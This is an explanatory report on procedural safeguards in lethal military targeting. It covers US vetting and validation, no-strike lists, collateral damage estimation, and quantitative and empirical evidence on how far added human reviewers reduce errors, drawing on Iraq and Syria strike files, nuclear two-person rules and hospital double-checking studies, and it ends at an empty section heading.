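# Procedural safeguards for lethal targeting decisions: multi-person sign-off, machine image classification and operator-error prediction

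## What a targeting decision involves and how it goes wrong

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. A target can be almost anything the force considers acting against, such as a building, a person, a radar or an organisation. The response need not be lethal, but when it is a bomb or a missile, a wrong choice can kill people whom the law protects. Armed forces have built long procedures of checks and approvals to prevent that. Those procedures have failed with humans in the loop, including in 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in February 2026, when a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran.

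Three safeguards address the problem. Multi-person sign-off requires several people, including intelligence analysts, lawyers and a commander, to agree before a strike goes ahead. Machine image classification uses software to sort what a satellite or drone camera has recorded. A force can use it to propose targets, or to warn of something its people have overlooked, such as a red cross on a roof. Operator-error prediction tries to estimate when a person is about to make a mistake, so that someone can slow the decision down or add a check. It is the least developed of the three and is still mainly a research subject.

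### One building, from database entry to strike

In the US system, a potential target such as a building goes through a six-phase cycle. The cycle starts with the commander's objectives. According to a study guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the remaining phases are target development and prioritisation, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment.

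The building enters as a database record with coordinates, a description and a presumed function, such as "militia headquarters". The record is based on an informant's report that a militia leader visits and a satellite image of vehicles outside. Analysts then vet the target, which means checking the accuracy of the intelligence. They consider how old the report is, whether anything independent supports it, and what else the vehicles might be. In *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (IHL is international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict), Voss (2025), an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, points out that a photograph shows only one moment and cannot show the inside of a building. She adds that video trained on one spot misses whatever happens outside the frame.

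Staff also check the location against the no-strike list, a database of protected places such as schools and hospitals. The next step, validation, is to check whether a strike on the building would be lawful, whether the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a force may use its weapons) permit it, and whether it would help the operation. Specialists then match a weapon to the building and produce a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects nearby. If the estimate is high, the decision can move to a more senior commander. If the commander approves the strike, aircraft or other forces receive the task. Before releasing a weapon, they must still have positive identification, which means being as certain as the rules of engagement require that the target is lawful.

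After a strike, assessors mainly check whether the weapon worked. Hathaway and Khan, a Yale law professor and an investigative reporter, found in *“Mistakes” in War* (2024) that US forces film the aftermath for this purpose and do not routinely assign anyone to look for civilian dead.

Their evidence is more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018, including real cases like the imaginary building. In March 2017 the US-led coalition against Islamic State (ISIS) struck four sites in Tabqa, Syria. The file for one "headquarters" relied on a single report almost six months old, with no surveillance video. The building had come off a no-strike list because of a poorly supported claim that only ISIS used it. Another site, a "weapons factory", had been a bakery and food distribution centre, and its intelligence packages were ten and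 twenty-eight months old. All four sites had passed a final review two days before the strikes. The military later concluded that ten civilians had died at the two sites it had listed as headquarters.

All of this describes a deliberate target, one that a force identifies early enough to put in a plan. A dynamic target is identified too late for that, and commanders approve it in minutes or hours. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018) divides the work into the steps find, fix, track, target and engage. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targets with fixed ones and dynamic targets with mobile ones. The imaginary building is fixed, but it becomes a dynamic target when a gunman fires from its roof. Something similar happened in the al-Jadida district of Mosul in March 2017, when a US aircraft attacked two ISIS snipers on a rooftop. The bomb set off explosives inside,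 the building collapsed, and 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors died, along with four next door. According to Hathaway and Khan, military investigators concluded that the officer who approved the strike did not know the civilians were there and could not have predicted it.

### What the law requires

The duties that govern the choice of target include distinction and proportionality. Distinction forbids attacks that target civilians or civilian objects, or that fail to discriminate between them and military targets. Proportionality applies when the target is military, and forbids causing civilian loss "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This comparison depends on what the attacker expected beforehand, so the death toll alone does not show whether the attack was a breach.

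Verification procedures most directly serve the duty of precaution. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Queguiner, in an inventory of these precautions, adds that all of them are limited by what is feasible. A staff with three weeks and a spare drone must therefore do more to check a building than a patrol under fire from its roof. Defenders also have obligations. The main example in Diakonia's *Principle of precautions in attack* is that they should not place military objects close to civilian ones.

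In *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counted 169 states bound by Protocol I in April 2010. The United States has not ratified it, but the main rules on the conduct of hostilities are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they sign a treaty. The ICRC notes that this law covers both wars between states and wars against armed groups.

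The law sets no percentage for how sure a commander must be. Voss reports that an international meeting of experts reached no consensus on the standard, although every proposal contained the word "reasonable", "honest" or both. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol is stricter about doubt. Under it, a planner who has even slight doubt must call for more information and, if necessary, further reconnaissance. A commander who hears "likely headquarters" may also take it as much firmer than the analyst meant. US intelligence analysts may call something "likely" when they put its probability at 55 per cent, and Voss observes that operations staff and intelligence staff use different standards for such words.

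Whether a strike was lawful is a separate question from whether it was a mistake. Suppose the imaginary building is a clinic. A commander who bombs it knowing that it is used only to treat patients commits an unlawful attack. A commander who bombs it after every feasible check has indicated a headquarters has made a mistake, but may not have broken the law. Suppose instead that the building is a headquarters with a family living upstairs. A commander who knows about the family and strikes anyway, judging their deaths proportionate, has made no factual error. The strike is lawful if that judgement is sound and unlawful if the expected harm is excessive.

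These distinctions are not always clear. Hathaway and Khan argue that calling a strike a mistake does not settle whether anyone is guilty of a crime, because several international courts have found criminal intent in recklessness, where a person sees a serious risk to civilians and goes ahead. They concede that the case law is inconsistent. An attack on a place on a no-strike list is also not always unlawful, because a place may be listed for policy reasons alone, according to a reservation recorded in NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016).

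The most important distinction for designing safeguards is between civilian deaths caused by error and those the rules permit. Even a perfect check that finds a family upstairs will only make the forecast of deaths more accurate if the rules still allow the strike. One of the Iraq files shows the difference. In early 2017, planners were about to bomb a house they had listed as sleeping quarters for ISIS fighters when surveillance showed three children on the roof. The next day, the children were included in the casualty estimate, and the house was listed as a weapons manufacturing facility, a category valuable enough to justify the strike without review by a higher authority. After the strike, New York Times reporters visited and found that twelve civilians had died. They found no evidence of an ISIS target at the impact site and learned that an ISIS sleeping place across the street had escaped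 damage. The case therefore also involved an error, but the children's presence was known before the strike.

### How civilians come to harm

Most civilian harm in US and allied operations seems to have been unforeseen. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a federally funded US research centre, gives the fullest classification of incidents. It draws on CNA's case reviews in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, and gives the number of incidents as about 2,000 in one passage and several thousand in others. In most of the cases reviewed, the people who decided on the attack had not anticipated civilian harm.

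Accidental harm can be divided into misidentification and collateral damage. In a misidentification, the attacker hits the intended target, which turns out to be civilian. Sometimes the cause is misperception. When soldiers at checkpoints shone green lasers to warn drivers, some drivers took green as a signal to proceed, and the soldiers read the approaching car as a threat. Before the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, observers took the careful loading of a package into a car as a sign of a bomb plot. In other cases the cause is misassociation, where good information about a real target is linked to the wrong person or place. For example, a drone crew might follow a fighter's car through traffic, lose sight of it for a moment, and then follow a similar car with a family in it.

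Collateral damage, in this scheme, means that the target was valid but civilians near it were harmed. They may have been out of sight indoors when staff made the estimate, or may have arrived after it, even seconds before the strike. The weapon may also miss, damage the house next door, or set off explosives that nobody knew about.

Each mechanism needs a different remedy. US and allied forces in Afghanistan tried to reduce civilian deaths between 2006 and 2008, but incidents kept rising. Lewis and Ilachinski attribute the failure to a false assumption that the forces were hitting real targets with civilians nearby. About half the time, the supposed target was itself civilian. More precise bombs do not protect the victims of that error, and neither do collateral damage estimates, which forecast harm around the target on the assumption that the target was correctly identified.

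The proportions in Iraq and Syria look very different. According to a New York Times analysis cited by Hathaway and Khan, misidentification played a part in only 4 per cent of the cases that the military accepted as credible, but 17 per cent at the casualty sites that reporters visited. Failure to detect civilians accounted for a fifth of cases in the military's files and 37 per cent of credible cases at the visited sites. More than half of the military's credible cases involved someone who came into view between the weapon's release and its impact, but these cases accounted for only 10 per cent of the casualties it acknowledged.

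The gap is probably due in part to how the military investigated. Across all the assessments, Hathaway and Khan found one visit to a strike site and one other case in which investigators interviewed survivors or witnesses. Otherwise the military relied almost entirely on video, which can show a man walking into the frame but is poor at showing whether the people under the rubble were a family or a militia. The 4 per cent figure is therefore more likely too low than too high. The 17 per cent figure is not a campaign-wide rate either, since the places reporters can reach are not a random sample, and Afghanistan was a different war. Still, the figures support the view that misidentification is common enough to need its own safeguard, and that a force which studies only its own footage will tend to underestimate it.

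### Counting errors

Shares of harmful strikes cannot be used to work out how often a check goes wrong, because they leave out the cases it got right. That requires a count of everything examined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts or software screen 10,000 buildings, correctly flag 90 per cent of the military ones, and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the civilian ones. A human reviewer then looks at every flagged building, approves all the military ones, and wrongly approves one in five of the civilian ones. The two columns differ only in how many of the 10,000 buildings are military.

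| | 1 in 10 is military | 1 in 100 is military |
|---|---|---|
| Military buildings among the 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Missed targets | 100 | 10 |
| False positives | 450 | 495 |
| Civilian share of all flagged buildings | 33% | 85% |
| False positives that the reviewer approves | 90 | 99 |
| Civilian share of all approved buildings | 9% | 52% |

A false positive is a civilian person or object that the check wrongly classifies as a lawful target, and a missed target is a military one that it fails to flag. The base rate is the share of the examined buildings that are military, which is 10 per cent in one column and 1 per cent in the other. The check is equally accurate in both, finding 90 per cent of the targets. But in the 1 per cent column, 85 per cent of the buildings it flags are civilian, because there are so many more civilian buildings that it can misclassify.

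Human error probability is the estimated chance that a person performs a given task wrongly. For the reviewer's task of rejecting civilian buildings it is 0.2, so the reviewer stops four out of five false positives. Even so, more than half of the approved buildings in the right-hand column are civilian. The 0.2 is an average, and a reviewer will do better with good imagery and an hour to spare than with a blurred picture at the end of a night shift. Operator-error prediction is an attempt to tell those situations apart before the strike.

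## Who must approve a strike, and what each person checks

The reviewer in that example represents a chain of people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, US targets have traditionally passed through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who turn intelligence into a plan for a strike), lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. Each answers a different question, and most work from what someone earlier in the chain wrote.

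Two published Joint Chiefs of Staff rulebooks set out most of the procedure. *Target Development Standards* (2016) covers the path from a proposal to an approved target list, and *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) covers protected places and forecasts of civilian harm. Both are about ten years old. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition of the collateral damage instruction, and Defense Daily describes an edition issued between 2015 and 2024 as classified. A list of directives from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) marks the standing rules of engagement and the procedure for approving sensitive targets as secret. The public texts show how the checks relate to each other but are a poor guide to the thresholds that apply today.

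### What each person sees

The intelligence analyst works most directly with the evidence. For the imaginary militia headquarters, the analyst uses the informant's report and the satellite image to work out what the building is and what it does for the enemy. The analyst then enters these conclusions in an electronic target folder, along with the location, a code for the building's function and a record of the sources. A separate reviewer checks that the folder meets the standards and returns it with reasons if it does not. The reviewer is more likely to catch a missing source than a false one, because a complete folder can still contain false information.

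The imagery specialist marks the building's outline and identifies the buildings around it. This person can stop or narrow a target by finding something protected inside the outline. If there is a school on a military base, for example, the rules require staff to record it as a separate facility and assume that it is in civilian use unless they have confirmed otherwise.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a further human check 24 to 48 hours before a strike, citing former military officials and unnamed people familiar with the Iran campaign. Reviewers who spot an anomaly can send the target for a software comparison of new and old satellite images. On this account, that comparison is the best way to reveal a change, but it happens only if someone already suspects one.

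The targeteer receives the folder and considers which part of the building to hit and with what weapon. An analyst who has passed a five-day course then estimates the harm to the neighbours. The analyst must stop if nobody has positively identified the target or confirmed that it is a valid military one, but only checks that others have made the identification and does not repeat it. Software now does some of the staff work around this stage. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Maven Smart System, a data and planning platform made by Palantir, is used between the initial intelligence and the later reviews. They said that before the attack on Iran, it cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes.

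The lawyer checks whether the target is lawful and whether the strike needs restrictions, such as a limit on its timing, then makes a recommendation to the commander, who decides. The published approval steps do not require the lawyer to read the informant's report. A legal opinion based on the folder is in effect a conditional opinion that the force may attack the target if it is a militia headquarters.

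The commander receives the agencies' votes, the lawyer's advice, the damage estimate and a ranked list of targets, usually at a meeting that considers many targets together. The commander judges whether hitting each target would serve the operation enough to justify the risk. The commander can refuse, impose restrictions or ask for more information, but normally works from summaries.

The launch crew gets an order with a location, a weapon and any restrictions. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction, weapons operators share responsibility for identifying the target and looking for civilians nearby before they fire. How much they can do depends on the weapon. A drone crew watches live video and can call off the attack if children appear, while sailors who launch a cruise missile from hundreds of kilometres away cannot see the building. Even the drone crew mostly confirms that the building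 on the screen matches the one in the target folder, and a match does not show what people use the building for.

### Vetting and validation

In vetting, the command that wants the strike sends the folder to four outside agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses imagery) and the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications). They normally have ten working days for a batch of about twenty targets, or 48 hours if the command can justify the urgency. They examine nine elements, including the building's location, function and significance, and the sourcing of the intelligence about it. Each agency can agree, agree with comments, disagree and give reasons, or abstain because it has no relevant expertise or intelligence.

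Each agency votes only on what its own kind of intelligence can show, so the vote count can overstate the evidence for a target. Suppose an analyst identifies a building as a headquarters from one informant's report. The imagery agency agrees that the building stands at the stated coordinates and that vehicles gather there. Two agencies have nothing on it and abstain. The CIA agrees because it holds the same informant's report. The commander sees two votes in favour and none against, but the claim that the building is a headquarters still depends on one informant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid staff to record a missing vote as an abstention, and the commander must be told that the agency never answered. An agency that disagrees must explain why, but its vote is not a veto.

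The commander, or a general or admiral with delegated authority, must validate a candidate before it becomes a target. A building is validated once for a planning list and again, closer to the strike, for the list approved for attack. A building validated for planning can still be restricted, and striking it can be banned completely for political reasons.

Commanders can skip some checks and not others:

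| Check | Status in the published rules |
|---|---|
| Vetting by intelligence agencies | Advised, but the commander may forgo it |
| Validation with a lawyer's recommendation | Required, though commands may adapt the procedure |
| Comparison with the latest no-strike list | Required before an attack |
| Images under 90 days old for the damage estimate | Expected; the commander may accept 180 days if nothing suggests a change |
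| Collateral damage estimate | Required for most bombs, missiles and artillery, but not for direct-fire weapons such as tank cannon |
| Review by a civilian-harm team | Optional |

A commander may therefore skip vetting, the check on whether a building is a headquarters, but not the check on whether bombing a headquarters is lawful. Skipping vetting can be practical because a target may disappear long before ten working days are up. The Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless advise against it and warn that it may significantly increase the commander's risk. In their general targeting doctrine, they also let commanders depart from the prescribed procedure in circumstances the commanders judge exceptional.

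Civilian-harm teams map where civilians live and work, assess who is likely to be present and suggest less dangerous ways to strike. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the teams' reviews had become routine in recent years. No such team reviewed the Minab school before the strike. By then the Pentagon had cut the team at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack, from ten people to one. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

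Approval also expires. Each command decides how old the intelligence behind a target may be. Once the intelligence passes that limit, the target should come off the list until staff have vetted and validated it again. Before the limit, agencies vet the target again only if someone has observed a significant change in its function, so it matters where people record their observations. According to a Bloomberg report cited by the Los Angeles Times, an analyst noticed changes at the Minab site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

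### The no-strike list

To start a no-strike list, staff search the main US military intelligence database, which gives each facility a code for its function, for hospitals, schools, places of worship, refugee camps, dams and similar places. Other government departments and allies can report places that the search missed. If a place is at risk, the command can add it before anyone has verified the report.

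The regional commander approves the no-strike list. Staff compare it with the target lists whenever any of these lists changes, and check every target against the latest version before an attack. If fighters take over a school, the regional commander or a designated representative must remove it from the no-strike list before staff can treat it as a barracks. Staff must record when and why it was removed, and add a second code for its hostile function. The original code stays in the database, which makes it easier to restore protection later.

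This system works for places whose function the database records correctly. If an entry codes a school as a barracks, the search for schools will not find it and the comparison will show no conflict. An analyst, a targeteer and a lawyer could each repeat the check and miss the error because they all rely on the same entry. The age limit on images does not solve this problem. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, it applies to images used for the damage estimate and does not require anyone to update the intelligence database.

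### How the damage estimate moves a decision upward

The collateral damage estimate, which can send a decision to a more senior commander, has up to five levels. At level 1 the analyst draws a danger area around the target, wide enough for the effects of almost any conventional US weapon. If it contains nothing civilian, the estimate is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise the analyst tries smaller danger areas, for precision-guided weapons at level 2 and for particular weapons at level 3. Level 4 normally requires the warhead to explode inside the target or underground to contain the fragments. As the danger area shrinks, the attacker has fewer ways to carry out the strike.

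A low estimate still allows some risk. At levels 1 to 3, it means that an unprotected person standing in the open at the edge of the danger area has a less than 10 per cent chance of being seriously wounded. At level 4, where civilians are assumed to be indoors, it means less than 1 per cent structural damage to the buildings around the target.

At level 5 the analyst forecasts casualties if something civilian remains inside the danger area or if the target itself has both military and civilian uses. In an invented example, population tables put twelve people in the house next to the headquarters at night, and the weapon would kill or injure a quarter of them, so the forecast is three casualties. Under the 2015 rules, the analyst compared this forecast with a cut-off set for the operation. If the cut-off was five, the estimate was low and the decision could stay at the same level of authority.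 If the cut-off was zero, the estimate was "5-High" and the target had to go through the sensitive-target procedure, which could take it to the defense secretary or the president. Planners could also look for a time of day when fewer people were at home.

Defense Daily reports that the military removed the numerical cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that such a number forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. Rules of engagement may still set other limits, but the secrecy around them makes it hard to say when a decision must now go to a higher-ranking officer.

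The estimate still assumes that the target has been identified correctly. If a school stands alone on open ground but is listed in the folder as a barracks, the danger area appears to contain no civilian objects, so the estimate is low at level 1. Misidentification, the error that could kill the most civilians, can therefore make the strike look safe enough for a junior approver. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge feedback from operations that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. The method also leaves out unpredictable passers-by, malfunctioning weapons and hidden explosives like those in al-Jadida.

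### When there is less time

If a gunman fires from the roof of the imaginary building, there is no time for a ten-day vote. A controller on the ground, an artillery observer or the aircrew can make a field estimate of the damage, usually by voice, using distances from the same tables. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded, riskier form of the estimate. They want at least one certified analyst in the approval chain and normally rule out level 4 because it takes more refined analysis. Staff must still check the target against the no-strike list.

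If the building is on that list, the command must take it off the list before attacking, unless intelligence confirms that the enemy is using the building and the strike cannot wait, or troops are taking fire from it.

The shorter sequence gives one person several jobs. A pilot may have to interpret the image, judge the danger to people nearby and release the weapon. The pilot sees more of the raw evidence than a commander does at a targeting meeting, but fewer people could notice a mistake.

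In self-defence, one person may make the decision alone. The damage estimate does not limit the right of US troops to defend themselves, but they may use force only in response to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, and no more than a decisive response requires. A person may have seconds to judge whether someone is attacking or about to attack. The captain of the USS Vincennes judged wrongly when he mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter.

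### NATO and French procedures

NATO also uses a six-phase targeting cycle, but its members do not agree on every definition. In a reservation to the alliance's doctrine, published by NATO, the United States notes that it defines "target" more narrowly and may follow its own doctrine in coalition operations. Coalition members commonly keep a national veto. An officer known as a red card holder can refuse to let their country's forces take part in a strike that its law or policy forbids. This veto is stronger than a US lawyer's recommendation or an intelligence agency's vote, but it may not prevent the strike, because another coalition member can carry it out.

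France's joint military doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents its collateral damage method as a decision-support tool, not a restrictive framework. Under the US instruction, commanders similarly should not use a collateral damage estimate as their only reason to delay fire on a lawful target. A high estimate can change who decides or which weapon the force uses, but it does not by itself prohibit the strike.

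### The nuclear two-person rule

The best-known military safeguard that requires more than one person protects against a different danger, an officer who tries to start a war alone. In US nuclear forces, at least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone works with a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act. In an underground launch centre for intercontinental missiles, two officers check the codes in a launch order against sealed codes that they hold, and must then turn their keys together.

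The rule works well because both officers can check whether the codes match, and that question has a definite answer. But if a president orders a launch because of a false warning of incoming missiles, the order is genuine and the codes match, so two officers who follow the procedure will launch. They have not seen the warning data, and judging it is not their job.

Requiring several signatures can prevent a rogue officer from bombing a building without permission, but it doesn't establish whether the building is a clinic, since everyone who signs may believe the same false description. An additional signer can be an effective check on the facts only if they have access to the reports and images behind the description, enough time to study them and the power to stop the strike. The agencies that vet US targets come closest to meeting these conditions because they can consult their own intelligence,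 but the commander can proceed without their votes or overrule them.

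## How much protection each extra signature adds

An extra reviewer is useful when they catch an error that the others missed. How often that happens depends partly on each reviewer's accuracy, but more on whether the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

### If reviewers err independently

Suppose that a target folder wrongly describes a clinic as a militia headquarters. Each reviewer has a probability p of missing the error, and one objection is enough to stop the strike. If the reviewers' errors are independent, one person's failure has no bearing on the next person's. The probability that all n reviewers miss the error is then p multiplied by itself n times:

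P(all n miss) = pⁿ

If each reviewer independently approves 10 per cent of invalid targets (p = 0.1), one reviewer lets through 100 of every 1,000, two let through 10, and three let through 1. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) applies the same calculation to detection rates. If one inspector finds 70 per cent of faulty components, two independent inspectors will find 91 per cent and three will find 97.3 per cent.

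The formula assumes that every objection counts. Where a commander can overrule objections, as in US vetting, pⁿ overstates the protection.

### When one mistake makes the next more likely

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long had to estimate how often a second person will repeat the first person's error. A standard method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1983) set out in their *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. It has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the chance that a person errs when the person before them has erred. In the table, N is the chance that the next reviewer errs when the previous review doesn't influence them. The last two columns assume that N is 0.1 for every reviewer.

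| Dependence between reviewers | Chance that the next reviewer errs after the previous one has | With N = 0.1 | Invalid targets that pass three reviewers, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.145 | 2 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.23 | 5 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 30 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 100 |

Under high dependence, the first reviewer misses the error with probability 0.1. If the first misses it, the second does too with probability 0.55 instead of 0.1, and if both miss it, the third also does with probability 0.55. The probability that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.03, which is thirty times the figure for independent reviewers.

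Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the equations for low, moderate and high dependence are weighted averages of 1 and N, the reviewer's probability of erring when working alone. The weight on 1 is 5 per cent for low dependence, about 14 per cent for moderate and 50 per cent for high. Under high dependence, it is as if the next reviewer copied the previous verdict half the time and judged independently the other half. Even a reviewer who would almost never err alone will then repeat half of the earlier reviewer's mistakes.

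According to Yang and Park, these weights never had a documented technical basis, and the handbook itself recommended revising them once data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated the weights from records of students starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimated dependence ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. But each estimate came from only 12 to 16 trials, and the same student performed both actions. Every pair also had one or two trials in which both actions failed, which may make dependence look stronger than it usually is. The THERP equations can show how sensitive a chain of approvals is to dependence, but they cannot predict how often a real chain will fail.

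### A false record that everyone trusts

Now let c be the share of invalid targets that rest on a false record which every reviewer trusts. All the reviewers will approve these targets, and the independence formula applies only to the rest:

P(all n miss) = c + (1 − c)pⁿ

If c is 0.05 and p is 0.1, one reviewer lets through 145 of every 1,000 invalid targets, two let through about 60, and three let through 51. Ten or even a hundred reviewers would still let through about 50. The joint miss rate can never fall below c, because c is the share of invalid targets that extra reviewers would not catch. Press reports suggest that the school in Minab was one of these targets.

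In this example, finding half of the false records would spare 25 targets per 1,000. Once two reviewers have signed, further signatures could spare at most 10 per 1,000, however many are added. Finding false records requires evidence from outside the record, such as a recent image, a second informant or a phone call to someone who knows the street.

Some targets are also harder to judge than others, which makes reviewers' errors dependent even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose nine in ten invalid targets are easy, and each reviewer misses 5 per cent of them. The tenth is hard, like a bakery that looks like a weapons factory from the air, and each reviewer misses 55 per cent of those. The average error rate is still 0.1, but three reviewers working separately will let through about 17 of every 1,000 invalid targets, instead of the 1 expected if their errors were independent.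 Almost all of those 17 will be hard targets. The average error rate is therefore not enough to predict what a panel of reviewers will miss.

Dependence also makes a large difference in the earlier example of 10,000 buildings, of which 1 in 100 was military. A single reviewer with an error rate of 0.2 approved 99 civilian buildings and 90 military ones. Three independent reviewers would approve about 4 civilian buildings, or 4 per cent of all approvals. With high dependence, three reviewers would approve about 36, or 28 per cent.

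### Seeing the first answer

The checking procedure can also make one reviewer's judgment depend on another's. Hospitals have studied this more than armed forces have, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse checks the details without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying "this is the 5 milligrams for bed four, can you sign?"

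*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed figures. Observers in a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses and recorded how they checked each one. A reviewer who did not know how the doses had been checked then compared them with the patients' records. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses carried out 3,296 primed checks and only 36 independent ones, and the rest were missing or incomplete. An auditor counting signatures would have concluded that nurses nearly always followed the policy.

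For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Only 36 of the checks were independent, so the result is evidence about the primed checks that the rule had produced and provides almost no evidence about how well independent checking works.

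Where double-checking was optional, nurses chose to do it for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower for those doses. This may be because people check more carefully when they have a reason to. But careful nurses may also be more likely to ask for a check, so the check itself may not have prevented the errors. The study was observational and cannot separate these explanations.

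Other hospital evidence is also mixed. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) covered thirteen studies, but only three were of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. None of the thirteen measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients, and only three reported whether and how they had separated independent from primed checks. Some individual studies are more favourable. In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, double-checking was associated with a 30 per cent lower risk that a patient would miss a dose. A hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, linked double-checking to lower odds of errors that possibly or probably caused harm.

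The results may be so weak partly because double-checks are often superficial. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which hospital staff had to spot errors and hazards in giving opioids, the median participant completed one of the seven steps of the double-check. Researchers who observed children's wards for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* found that staff had come to use primed checking to satisfy a two-signature rule with too few people and too little time. One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A targeting officer could make the same argument about a building that several colleagues have already validated.

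Rank can have a similar effect. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes junior nurses who may hesitate to question what a senior colleague has prepared. A captain needs better evidence and more confidence to disagree with a colonel who has already called a building a headquarters than to give an opinion first.

*Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains in a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. Participants were also better at matching tasks than at tasks that required them to combine and analyse information. In targeting, comparing coordinates with a no-strike list is a matching task, but deciding whether the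 vehicles outside a building belong to militia leaders or to patients requires analysis. Good performance on the first may therefore give too much confidence about the second.

### Leaving the work to someone else

People may also work less hard when they know that someone else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports experiments in which participants supervised an automated system, alone or with a partner, while doing other tasks. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer of the system's failures than people working alone. The combined results of two such people were no better than those of one person working alone. When partners expected feedback on their individual performance, each did about as well as a person working alone, and pairs then did better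 than one person.

*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes a case in which two pilots were both supposed to confirm the identity of two helicopters. The second pilot could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly. The second pilot's nominal confirmation contained no information about whose helicopters they were.

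People who share a checking task do not always loaf. Cymek tested for loafing in a task modelled on breast-cancer screening, in which two radiologists often read the same X-rays. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared 36 times. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. People working alone found 40 per cent of the targets and pairs found 71 per cent. Two independent inspectors should have found about 65 per cent based on the solo results, or about 73 per cent based on the pair members' own detection rates, which happened to be somewhat higher. The pairs therefore performed almost as well as independent inspectors would, and there was no sign that anyone had reduced their effort.

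In Cymek's second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but were generated by a script. The marks were correct for the first three quarters of the task, then stopped, although targets kept appearing. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds per image, against 8.9 seconds for first inspectors and 7.6 seconds for people working alone. Only the gap between first and second inspectors was statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that seeing a colleague's marks made people work less hard than they would alone. Pairs found 67 per cent of the targets in the last quarter, slightly more than the 63 per cent expected from two people working alone. Cymek had found a large drop in second inspectors' effort in an earlier experiment where participants also had other tasks, and suggests that a high workload may be the reason. A targeting officer with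 twenty folders to review may be closer to the conditions of that earlier experiment.

In the second experiment, the script never marked anything falsely, so no participant had to reject a colleague's mistaken claim to have found a target. That is the case that matters most for targeting, and a reviewer who receives the folder on the mislabelled clinic faces it.

### Can an extra reviewer make things worse?

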